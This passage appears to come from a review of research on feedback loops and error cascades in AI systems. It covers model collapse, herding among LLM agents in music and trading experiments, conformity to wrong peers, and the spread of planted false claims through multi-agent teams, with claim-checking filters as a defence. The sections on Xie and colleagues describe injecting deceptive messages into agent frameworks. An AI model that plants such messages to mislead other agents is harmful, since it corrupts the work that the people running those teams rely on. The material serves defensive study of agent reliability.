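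A change of one unit in the model shifts the data by at most ε, and each unit of shift in the data moves the next model by at most β/γ. The loop gain is therefore at most εβ/γ, and if this is less than 1, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any of the assumptions fails. One assumption, that the loss curves sharply upward around a single minimum, is false for most neural networks, but *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves that retraining can still converge without it under a different assumption about how the data respond.

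There may also be no stable model, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a mathematical example. A navigation service could run into the same problem. If all drivers take whichever of two roads the service predicts will be faster, that road jams, so the next day's model sends everyone down the other. The service could settle only if it split the drivers between the roads.

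Perdomo and colleagues' theory assumes that there is only one developer and that the same model always produces the same data. Neither assumption holds in a market where several firms retrain on data that the others' models have affected. A bank could measure its own gain at 0.3 and conclude that it was safe, while four such banks lending to the same borrowers had a combined gain of 1.2.

A similar loop arises when developers train models on text written by earlier models. Researchers call the resulting loss of variety and accuracy "model collapse". Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one product description in 1,000 mentions a particular fault, and the next model learns only from 1,000 descriptions that the current model wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fault. If so, neither the next model nor its successors can learn about it from the text.

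Developers don't have to throw away the original data when they train a new model. Suppose each model overstates customer satisfaction by 2 percentage points more than its training data do. If each model is trained only on its predecessor's output, the error grows from 2 points to 4, then 6, and so on without limit. If half of each training set is original data, only half of the previous error carries over before the model adds its own 2 points, so the error settles at 4 points. If 90% of the data is machine-written, it settles at 20. The machine-written share acts as the loop gain, and in this simple model collapse occurs only if that share is 100%.

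Developers can also check machine-written text before using it, such as by discarding programs that don't run, but an error that the checker shares with the writer will get through. Keeping up the share of human-written text is harder with text from the open web, where developers often can't tell which pages people wrote.

### Are such accidents normal?

Watts compared his cascades to failures in complex organisations, which the sociologist Charles Perrow studied in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in complex ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't see, and they are tightly coupled, so one event follows another with little slack between them. As a result, operators misread what is happening and have no time to work out their mistake. Perrow called these accidents "normal"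 because they follow from the way the system is built, not because they are frequent.

Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Perrow doubted that more safety devices would solve such problems, because each device adds parts that can fail and interactions that people can misunderstand. He also argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled place conflicting demands on staff, because complexity requires operators who are free to improvise and tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately.

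Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied by studying organisations that seemed to escape this fate. On American aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power station, they found hazardous work with very few serious accidents. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, had several people watch the same operation and encouraged staff to report their own mistakes. To deal with the conflict Perrow had described, they changed how they worked under pressure. A carrier runs by rank in quiet periods, but during intense flying, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

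Neither side can settle the matter by counting accidents. A good record may reflect good practice or luck, and Watts's simulations show how long luck can last. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied the clean record of American nuclear weapons, found a series of near misses, and sided largely with Perrow. But Perrow's theory is hard to refute, because his defenders can always say that a system without accidents was less complex or less tightly coupled than it looked. That is partly true of aircraft carriers, because a pilot who is waved off can usually circle and try again, which gives the crew slack that a chemical reaction doesn't allow.

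But a system's slack depends partly on its design, which limits how much Perrow's argument can prove about automated systems in general. The argument applies best to agents that act within seconds, through links that nobody has mapped. It doesn't explain the booksellers' price spiral, in which two programs each followed one rule and changed their prices once a day. Either seller could have stopped the spiral on almost any day by looking at the price.

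## Experiments on herding among AI agents

How far a group herds depends on how much weight each member gives to the others' choices, and for AI agents only experiments can measure that weight. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment described here, in which 168,480 agents recommended songs and most groups herded more than people do. Two Federal Reserve economists had found the opposite a year earlier with a trading game. Both results can be right, because the agents' own evidence differed greatly between the two experiments.

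### The Music Lab, rebuilt for agents

In the Music Lab experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up parallel online music markets, or "worlds". They ran it twice, each time with 48 unfamiliar songs and nine worlds, eight of which showed download counts. Hashemi and colleagues kept this structure but replaced the human participants with AI agents. They used a music-generating program to make 48 new songs, which reduced the risk that the songs were in a model's training data.

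Each agent received a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. It saw the titles of the 48 songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. In worlds with social influence, it also saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent started. The agents exchanged no messages and could influence each other only through these counts.

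For each of 13 models, the researchers ran 17 worlds:

- one independent world, in which 1,440 agents saw no counts
- eight worlds with weak influence, in which 720 agents each saw the counts beside titles in random order
- eight worlds with strong influence, in which 720 agents each saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs at the top

Every world began with all counts at zero.

### Two measures of herding

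The first measure, divergence, compares a world with social influence with the independent world. If p is a song's share of all recommendations in the first and q is its share in the second, the formula is:

divergence = sum over all songs of p × log(p/q)

The divergence is zero if the shares are the same in both worlds, and it grows faster than the shift in shares. If two songs are equally popular in the independent world, a 60–40 split gives a divergence of about 0.02 and an 80–20 split gives about 0.19. Tripling the shift from 10 to 30 percentage points raises the divergence almost tenfold, so a large ratio between two divergences can reflect a smaller difference in behaviour.

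The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two parallel worlds. It stays low if the counts only lead a model to choose its existing favourites more often, because all eight worlds then differ from the independent result in the same way.

### How the agents compared with people

The agents' average divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Under strong influence, the eight non-reasoning models, which answer without working through intermediate steps, averaged 1.6. If all the songs had been equally popular initially, this would be equivalent to limiting all recommendations to a fifth of them. The five reasoning models averaged about 0.5, equivalent to using three-fifths of the songs, and the human figure was about 0.3, equivalent to three-quarters. OpenAI's GPT-5 came close to the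 human figure, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did.

Under strong influence, a song's share also differed between parallel worlds running on the same model, by an average of 2.4 percentage points. This is more than the average song's entire share (2.1%). When Hashemi and colleagues split the independent world into random halves, the difference was only 0.3 points. Models without reasoning were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were only modestly more unpredictable than people on average, and under strong influence three of them (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly less unpredictable than people.

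To see how much the first agents mattered, the researchers calculated how well the choices of the first 30 predicted those of everyone after them. They compared this with how closely a song's popularity matched its appeal in the independent world. In both cases, a correlation of 1 is a perfect match:

| Population | Popularity and independent appeal, weak influence | Same, strong influence | First 30 and later choices, weak influence | Same, strong influence |
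|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.740 | 0.557 | 0.316 | 0.723 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.858 |
| GPT-5 | 0.885 | 0.815 | 0.823 | 0.889 |
| GPT-4o | 0.666 | 0.673 | 0.765 | 0.792 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.305 | 0.118 | 0.792 | 0.998 |

In the Gemma worlds, the first 30 agents made at most 120 recommendations between them, but these practically fixed the ranking for the next 690 agents. GPT-5's high figures in the last two columns are weaker evidence of copying, because early and late agents shared the same tastes and would have agreed to some extent anyway. People followed the early visitors more closely than the songs' appeal only when the list put popular songs first.

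A herd that starts badly can still recover if later members keep acting on their own judgment. To test for this, Hashemi and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.633 to 0.773 under weak influence and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. The researchers note that the agents' herds might have corrected themselves in a longer run.

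More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the rank correlation between a model's divergence and its score on a general capability index was −0.85, where −1 means exactly reversed rankings. Under weak influence it was −0.55, which could more easily be due to chance with only 13 models. The most capable models were also mostly reasoning models, so the study can't separate the effects of capability and reasoning. GPT-5 nano, a small reasoning model, diverged further than some models without reasoning. Models that herded less did not necessarily recover from a bad start.

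### How far to trust the comparison

The comparisons among models are sounder than the comparison with people, since all 13 models saw the same songs and instructions. The people heard recordings, chose how many songs to sample, and downloaded songs, while the agents read lyrics, had to assess exactly four songs, and made recommendations. Hearing a song may give a person a stronger reason to disagree with the charts than lyrics give a model. Hashemi and colleagues did not run their version with people, which they say is the only way to rule out the differences in design as the explanation for the different results.

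Some of the herding probably came from the first step, where agents saw only each song's title and count. A song that no agent picked could not get a recommendation, however good its lyrics. When agents could pick 12 songs instead of four, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Making the models' answers less random did not reduce the divergence.

People tend to choose from the top of any list, even a random one, while most of the models picked almost evenly from all 48 positions. Part of the human herding under strong influence may therefore have been a habit of reading from the top rather than a response to popularity. If so, people and agents would differ more in how they respond to popularity than the study suggests.

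No song was objectively the best and no agent gained by being accurate, so following the counts was not necessarily a mistake. The study shows that a group's choices can differ from those its members would make separately, but not that the group would get a factual question wrong. All the agents in each population ran on the same model. Mixed groups, and agents that can argue with one another, might behave differently.

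### Traders that ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated a trading game that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader gets a private signal, either white, which suggests 100, or blue, which suggests 0. The signal is right 70% of the time. Traders act one at a time and can see the current price and all earlier trades. They state in advance what they would do with each signal, so the researchers can tell when the signal would not change a trader's decision. After a run of buying, a trader who would buy with either signal is herding, and one who would sell with either signal is a contrarian.

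The game has three versions. In the first, the price fully reflects every trade, so ignoring the signal is never profitable. In the second, the price moves too little because the market maker who sets it assumes that most trades carry no information, so copying earlier trades can be profitable. In the third, the price stays at 50, and copying is profitable once buyers outnumber sellers by two or sellers outnumber buyers by two, as with the pricing agents that form an informational cascade.

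Hansen and Lee averaged the results of four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. The professionals did not play the third version. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a later presentation of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, gave the share of human decisions that were herding:

| Version | Professionals who followed either signal | Agents that followed either signal | Professionals who herded | Agents that herded |
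|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price reflects every trade | 45.7% | 61.0% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Price moves too little | 50.9% | 97.4% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Price fixed at 50 | no data | 99.7% | no data | 0% |

The agents never herded, but the professionals seldom did either. Much of the gap in the second and third columns has causes other than herding. For example, in the first version, the professionals declined to trade on either signal in 12% of decisions, while the agents almost never declined.

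The agents also avoided herding because they mostly ignored the other traders, which is a poor reason. In one round, the price was about 62 after four buys, one sale and one decision not to trade. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, as if nobody else had traded. But three more buys than sales are worth almost three white signals. A blue signal cancels one of these, leaving nearly two, so the asset is worth about 83. With a white signal, it is worth 96. The agent should therefore have bought either way, but it planned to sell if the signal was blue.

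This mistake lowered the agents' earnings, which averaged 3.8 lire (the game's currency) in the second version. With a prompt that specified when copying would be profitable, they herded in 47% of decisions and earned about 15 lire. The bank's customers might prefer agents that herd when it is profitable, and an institution that tunes its models for profit could easily create them. However, traders who act on their own signals reveal information to later traders, so the agents' mistake had some benefit for the rest of the market.

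In the first version, the same habit made some agents contrarian. After a run of sales pushed the price down to 15.52, agents planned to buy even with a blue signal, because they valued the asset at 30.

Agents can also fail together without copying one another. Hansen and Lee changed the colours in the game so that red was the good signal and green the bad one, reversing the usual association. Claude 3.5 then got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good, while Claude 3.7 handled the change. If every trader in a market had used Claude 3.5, they would all have made the same error. Hansen and Lee deliberately left monoculture, where many agents use the same model, out of their study. They suggest that agents' reliance on private information could make reactions to news more varied. However, their computer drew a separate signal for each trader, whereas agents in a real market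 may read the same news with the same model.

### Why the two answers differ

When Hansen and Lee fixed the price at 50, the agents still followed their signals more than 99% of the time. Price therefore does not seem to explain the difference between the trading and song experiments, even though following a crowd of buyers usually means paying more and recommending a popular song involves no payment.

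Differences in capability don't explain it either. Older, weaker models herded more in the music experiment, so the traders, which ran on older models than several of the music agents, would be expected to herd more than those agents. Yet Llama 3, which does not work through intermediate steps, followed its own signal in every decision in the second and third versions of the trading game.

A more likely explanation is the difference in the agents' own evidence. The traders' instructions stated how accurate their signals were, and the traders could convert a signal into a value with one line of arithmetic. To use the crowd's information, they would have had to infer it from a list of trades. The music agents saw the crowd's verdict as a number beside each title, and at the first step they had no other information about a song except its title. Giving the music agents a private score for each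 song, with a stated accuracy, would test this explanation.

The studies also measure different things. In the trading game, an agent counts as herding only if the crowd completely overrides its signal, not if it just gives the crowd a little weight. When a music agent gives the counts a little weight, it makes a popular song slightly more popular, and the next agent sees the higher count. These small effects can add up to a large divergence over 720 turns. The trading game usually lasted only eight turns, although the agents did not herd when Hansen and Lee extended the second version to 20.

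### Misled more easily than corrected

In a simpler kind of experiment, researchers show a model other agents' answers to a question and see whether it changes its own. They usually write those answers themselves, which lets them control exactly what the model sees, but there is no feedback loop, so a cascade can't develop. According to Hashemi and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues found that models conformed more when a unanimous group was larger or sounded more confident, and when the model was less sure of its own answer.

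Conforming is harmless, or even useful, when the majority is right, but agents also follow majorities that are wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared the effects of peers who were all wrong, all right, or mixed. Compared with mixed peers, peers who were all wrong made a model much more likely to give up a right answer. Peers who were all right made it more likely to give up a wrong answer, but by much less. The two effects were measured on different questions, because a model can be misled only where it started out right and corrected only where it started out wrong. The questions it got wrong may be harder, so that even the right answer looks implausible to it.

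A made-up example shows why the imbalance matters. Suppose an agent answers 70 of 100 questions correctly alone. Its peers always agree with one another and are right 80% of the time, whether or not the agent was right. They contradict 14 of its right answers and offer the right answer to 24 of the questions it got wrong. If it follows them 60% of the time in both cases, it loses about 8 right answers, gains about 14 and ends up with 76. If it follows them 60% of the time when they are wrong but only 30% when they are right, it still loses about 8 but gains only about 7. It ends up with 69, one fewer than if it had ignored its peers, even though they are more accurate than it is.

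Qu and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably prevent harmful changes while preserving useful ones. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured both resistance, which is how well a model holds out against wrong peers, and receptivity, which is how readily it accepts correction from right ones. Across three sets of questions, six methods of reducing conformity generally improved one at the expense of the other, as did an instruction that the researchers wrote to avoid this trade-off.

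In the made-up example, an instruction that halved how often the agent followed its peers would save about four right answers and lose about four corrections, so the agent's score would stay at about 69. If the agent had been equally willing to follow right and wrong peers, the same instruction would lower its score from 76 to 73. A test that used only wrong peers would make the instruction look like a success in both cases.

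Exam questions whose answers a model could work out were an exception. On these, reasoning improved both resistance and receptivity, according to Hashemi and colleagues' account of the study, which covered 23 models. The trade-off remained, even with reasoning, on a set of very difficult science questions and on questions that required recalling a fact. Hussain and Nielbo conclude that conformity is highest where a model has no independent way to check its answer. This fits the contrast between the traders, who could calculate a value, and the music agents, who could not.

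The experiment also suggests that giving agents something to check their peers' answers against would be a better remedy than telling them to stand firm. In the heater chain, that might be yesterday's sales records. But the experiment used scripted peers and gave each model only one chance to respond, so agents that can question one another over several rounds might avoid the trade-off.

### Minorities that tip a group

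Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, studied how groups of agents settle on a shared name for something. Two agents at a time each choose a name from a list, and they succeed if their choices match. The groups arrived at shared names without central direction, and agents could follow a minority. The groups also amplified individual agents' biases towards particular names, so a preference that looks minor in a test of one agent can decide the outcome for a whole population.

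The researchers then tried to replace an established name. They started populations of 24 agents, or 48 for one of the models, all agreeing on one of two names, and added a committed minority that always used the other name. They counted a population as tipped once 95% of recent meetings succeeded again, which for 24 agents meant at least 69 of the last 72. Committed minorities could tip populations, and the researchers varied the size of the minority to find the point at which each population tipped. They tested both directions because a name that the model favours is harder to replace.

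These agents had a good reason to conform, since the game's only aim was to match a partner. Once enough partners used the new name, it made sense to switch, much as the deciders in Watts's networks switch when enough neighbours have done so. The music agents had no such reason, so the two experiments measure different kinds of influence. Because neither name was correct, the naming experiment also did not test whether a few agents with the right answer could move a group away from a wrong one as easily as a few mistaken agents could move a group away from the right one.

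## Experiments on errors passing through teams of AI agents

When AI agents divide up a job, each one builds on work that it often can't check. A programming agent takes the planning agent's design as given, and a reviewing agent reads what both produce. To study how a mistake spreads through such a team, researchers place one false statement at a known point in the workflow, let the agents finish the job, and count how many of them rely on it. These agents read one another's work, whereas the music agents saw only how popular each song was.

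### A false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues ran this experiment on six frameworks, software packages that connect agents into teams. Each team had three or four agents, including a reviewer. The false statement was an outdated notice that a data source had moved. An agent counted as adopting the notice if its output repeated or depended on it without explicitly rejecting it.

Two of the six frameworks connect agents in a chain, two in a star (workers report to a coordinator), and two in a mesh (all the agents read one shared conversation). The notice moved down the chains one agent at a time, spread to all the workers in a star at once after the coordinator adopted it, and reached every agent in a mesh within three steps. In five frameworks, every agent adopted it in every run. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did.

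The reviewers did not reliably stop the notice, probably because they had nothing to compare it with. A reviewer at the end of a chain reads a plan, a design and a program that agree with one another and all assume the data has moved. In one of the star-shaped teams, the reviewer read only the coordinator's instructions, not the other workers' messages.

### Trust in the source

Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's system-level instructions to give every run the same starting point. An operator writes these instructions, and developers train models to trust them more than ordinary messages. The experiment therefore measures what happens once a team has accepted an error as official, not how easily an agent accepts one from another agent.

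In a separate test, the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message and checked whether it corrupted the finished product. They ran each framework 60 times on each of three kinds of task: data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. A plainly worded claim corrupted the product in at most about 12% of runs for every combination of framework and task except mathematics on a chain built with MetaGPT, where it corrupted 47% of the answers. Messages they wrote to deceive the agents did far more damage.

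Trust may not explain the whole difference between the two experiments, because they also measured different things. Agents can repeat a false claim in discussion without it affecting the product.

The two star frameworks allow a cleaner comparison, because Xie and colleagues changed which agent's instructions contained the notice but measured adoption the same way. When the notice was in the coordinator's instructions, all the agents adopted it. When it was in a worker's instructions, adoption averaged 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. If just one agent in a team of four adopted the notice, the rate would be 25%, so in many runs even the worker who had it probably didn't use it.

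The gap probably arises because workers treat the coordinator's messages as instructions, while the coordinator treats theirs as results to judge or summarise. The shape of the network can't explain a gap this large, because each worker is only one step from the coordinator. If the coordinator accepted workers' messages as readily as they accepted its own, a worker's error would still reach everyone, just one round later.

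A coordinator can therefore block its workers' errors and spread its own. If each of the four agents started errors equally often, the coordinator's errors would account for between 68% and 77% of all adoptions at the measured rates. An operator who can check only one agent's output should check the coordinator's.

### Chains in which errors shrank

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors declined along chains of AI agents. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each later agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers planted no errors in these runs, so any errors came from the agents themselves.

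The researchers split each answer into single claims and gave it a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where a lower score means better-supported claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. In the two-agent chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of them and made 7.3% of them worse.

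These agents had an advantage over the ones that read the false notice. A language model has learned enough about photosynthesis to detect a mistake about it, but it has no way to check whether a particular company has moved its data.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, however, because the order of the models seems to have been fixed. To six decimal places, GPT-5.3's average score over the whole study equals the first agents' average, and Llama-3-70B's equals the third agents'. This implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama always went third, with DeepSeek-V3 between them. The score may have fallen partly because Llama writes more cautiously than GPT-5.3, whatever text it is given. Revision probably helped too, since a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, compared with 0.418 for one that answered once. Running the same chains with the models in random order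 would separate the two effects.

### What counts as an error

In the same three-agent chains, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An answer can become less accurate while its hallucination score improves, because deleting claims can improve the score. Part of the score comes from comparing each claim with a list of reference facts, and a claim that resembles none of them counts as unsupported even if it is true. Agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2% of the claims that Jamshidi and colleagues tracked.

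Suppose a first answer contains eight true claims and four false ones, and the next agent deletes three of the false claims and two of the true ones. The false share falls from 33% to 14%, but the reader loses two facts. The remaining false claim may also be the one that matters. If it is the stock count of 40 heaters, the ordering agent will still buy 360 more. A falling average score is therefore compatible with the result from Xie and colleagues, in which a single statement reached every agent.

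Definitions matter even more for some widely quotable figures in Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four designs of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave single agents and teams matching computing budgets. For each design, they report an "error amplification" factor, with a single agent set at 1:

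| Design | Who exchanges messages | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody; a program joins the answers together | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | A coordinator with all agents, plus some agents directly | 5.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator with all agents | 4.4 |

The factor of 17 in the first row estimates the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination, not the increase in mistakes. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average and independent teams on 37.0%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often (63.0% of tasks against 53.4%). Across the designs, this ratio was between about 1.1 and 1.3.

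The amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams doesn't measure a cascade between agents either, because agents in these teams never read one another's messages. They duplicate work and mistakes, and nobody compares their answers before the program combines them. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as their success relative to effort, the amplification factor no longer helped predict performance.

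The low factor for centralised teams is therefore a weak reason to prefer them. On financial analysis, where agents could study filings, news and operations separately, a coordinator raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depended on the one before, it lowered the rate from 56.8% to 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while the teams spent much of their budget telling each other things every member could already see.

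### Independent evidence

Whether a team recovers from an error depends heavily on how many of its members still have good information. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They used three sizes of the Chinese language model Qwen and six workflows, including a chain, a debate and a vote. They either put a factual error into the task input that several agents shared or gave the error to only one agent.

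The shared error lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error at a single agent lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. Some of this gap arose because the shared error entered the team at more points. But the agents were also unable to contradict or outvote the error because they had the same bad information.

The workflow also made a large difference. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8% in a mesh, but only from 34% to 28% in a workflow that sent work back for revision. A test with only clean inputs would therefore have favoured the mesh, which was the wrong design for an unreliable data feed.

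Evidence from outside the team can restore some independence. Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to one selected agent on questions without planted errors. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points on average, with 16% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). Giving the documents to every agent used far more tokens and was not consistently better. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, a model that looked up documents before answering was the only alternative tested that beat a single unaided answer on both accuracy and hallucination score. Its accuracy was only slightly higher (0.798 against 0.792), and its hallucination score was 0.333.

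### Predicting a team's errors from its members

Yu and colleagues estimated how errors would travel so they could choose which agent should receive the documents. They ran each question twice, with and without a planted error, and had a language model score how much the error changed what each agent read and wrote. From these scores, they estimated how much of a change in each agent's input shows up in its output. They then combined these estimates along the routes through the workflow.

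In a simplified example, a researcher agent passes on 80% of an error to a writer and a checker, and each of those passes on half of what it receives. A final editor keeps 60% of the writer's error and 20% of the checker's. The share that reaches the final answer is the sum over both routes:

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32

The actual method tracks four kinds of error at once, including factual mistakes and departures from the source, and allows for one kind turning into another. It treats each round of a feedback workflow as a separate step, so the sum always has a finite number of terms.

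The method ranked conditions well by how strongly the team would respond to an error. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the agents between the first input and the final output. The new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 or 0.26 for the simpler method. An operator could use it to decide which of two workflows is more exposed to errors, but not to estimate how much damage an error would do.

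Even the ranking needs to be replicated independently. The language model that scored the changes was given information about the planted error and told to ignore it, and this may have influenced its scores. All the agents were Qwen models, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether the method works for mixed teams or for workflows that change as they run.

A related method can find a faulty agent. When one agent fails, those after it also produce odd work, so the agent with the strangest output is not necessarily the cause. Yu and colleagues took each agent's decline and subtracted the part that the decline of the agents before it would explain. In a test with one agent switched off, this method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% when looking only at each agent's own change. The method requires a run of the same question in which no agent failed, which the operator of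 a live team may not have.

### Loops and late corrections

Agents that can reply to one another may never stop, whereas a chain of three agents stops after the third. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a two-week live test of AI agents, one message loop lasted nine days. Such a loop can start without a false claim. If every message draws exactly one reply, the loop gain is 1, so the exchange neither grows nor dies out. Each reply may be a sensible answer to the last message, and a filter for false statements would let them all through. A preset limit on the number of turns would end the exchange without anyone having to judge its content.

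The revision workflow in Yu and colleagues' study suggests that loops can also correct errors, because they give an agent a second chance to detect a mistake. But when other agents repeat an agent's claim back to it, it may treat the repetition as confirmation.

The longer an error circulates, the more work depends on it. Xie and colleagues introduced a correction at different stages of a software project and counted the rounds of work that already contained the error. On average, there were 1.0 such rounds when the correction came at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. This count would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction immediately, so it is not evidence for the growing resistance to correction that Xie and colleagues describe. It does show how much work has to be repaired. By step 6, somebody has to find and redo nearly four rounds of work, as well as tell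 the agents that the data has not moved.

### Filters between agents

Xie and colleagues built a filter to catch errors before other agents use them. It sits between the agents and leaves the team's structure unchanged. The filter splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the filter returns the whole message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest so that the team doesn't get stuck.

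Claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts cause most of the difficulty, and the filter has three settings for them. The fast setting labels them as uncertain, passes them on and keeps them out of the confirmed record. The balanced setting also uses a reference collection and a language model to check uncertain claims from influential agents, such as coordinators and summarisers. The strict setting checks every uncertain claim.

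The researchers tried the filter on one chain, one star and one mesh, and compared it with three other defences. In the first, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. The second, a message guard, replaced any message it judged unsafe, and the third, a route guard, checked which agent could hand work to which. A product counted as good if it was both usable and free of the planted error:

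| Defence | Free of the error | Good products | Time per good product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 92 seconds |
| Message guard | 79% | 11% | 99 seconds |
| Route guard | 76% | 16% | 65 seconds |
| Claim filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 150 seconds |
| Claim filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 180 seconds |
| Claim filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 218 seconds |

The two guards have fairly good results in the first column only because they often prevented the team from finishing a usable product. Rejecting a whole message or route also discards the correct work in it, while the claim filter keeps most of that work.

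A third of the trials behind these averages used plainly worded messages, which did little harm even without a filter. In the trials with deceptive messages, self-review kept about 6% of products free of the error, and the balanced filter kept about 90% free of it. The poor result for self-review is not surprising, because the agent looks for the mistake using the same information that led it to accept the mistake.

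The balanced setting did almost as well as the strict one with a little over half the tokens. This fits the difference between coordinators and workers in the earlier experiment, since checking a few influential agents covers most of the routes an error can take to reach everyone.

The filter was less reliable in the star, where even the strict setting let the error into 23% of products for one type of deceptive message. It also depends on its reference collection, which the researchers built themselves for tasks with known answers. A company's agents make many claims that no such collection contains, such as claims about last week's sales or a supplier's promises. On the fast setting, the filter would label those claims and let them through, and the other agents could still act on them.

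Xie and colleagues also removed parts of the strict filter to see which ones mattered. When it could still detect false claims but no longer block them or send them back, the agents kept building on claims it had identified as false. Only 3% of products stayed free of the error, compared with 2% when there was no filter. That version also used more tokens than any other in the comparison.

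## Simulated markets run by AI agents

Agents in a team pass errors to one another in messages, while trading agents can pass them through the market price, which each agent's orders move and all the others read. Researchers can't crash a real stock market to see how far errors spread this way, so they simulate small markets. They choose a rule for how trades move the price, add traders that respond to the price, and run the same day of market stress many times with different traders.

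The results of a simulated market depend on its rule for how far selling lowers the price. Suppose that selling 100,000 shares lowers the price by 1%. In some models the effect is proportional, so selling 400,000 shares lowers it by 4%. In others the effect grows with the square root of the amount sold, so selling 400,000 shares lowers it by only 2%. Under the second rule, each extra sale lowers the price by less than the one before, and a wave of selling tends to weaken. A simulated market can show what follows from such a rule and which remedies work under it, but it is a poor guide to the size of a real crash.

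### How alike the models' trades are

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, began by measuring how similarly different language models trade. They gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied the recent trend, the volatility, the analysts' views and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. For each model, they fitted a line that predicted its trades from the gap alone, then subtracted the predicted trades from the actual ones. If the line predicts that a model will buy 10 shares when the asset is $10 too cheap, but the model buys 14, the remainder is 4. They then calculated how closely the remainders moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

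The remainders of two models were more strongly correlated when the models were more capable. Whether the models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging over ever more models removed only about half of the variance of a single model's remainder, so even an unlimited number of models would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent deciders would.

Ross and colleagues don't establish why capable models trade alike. They suggest that models trained on overlapping data may pick out the same features of a situation, or that training on human preferences may push models towards the same kind of answer. The models may also have responded sensibly to the same information. The line took no account of the analysts' views that every model saw, so the remainder is not necessarily an error. Two models that sensibly sold on a negative report would look correlated,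 and a weaker model that responded erratically would look independent.

The evidence for the result about providers is limited. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company, too few to detect anything but a large effect. The measurement is stronger evidence that models from different companies have a lot in common, which is enough to limit what a customer gains by adding another vendor.

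### Sound and false information

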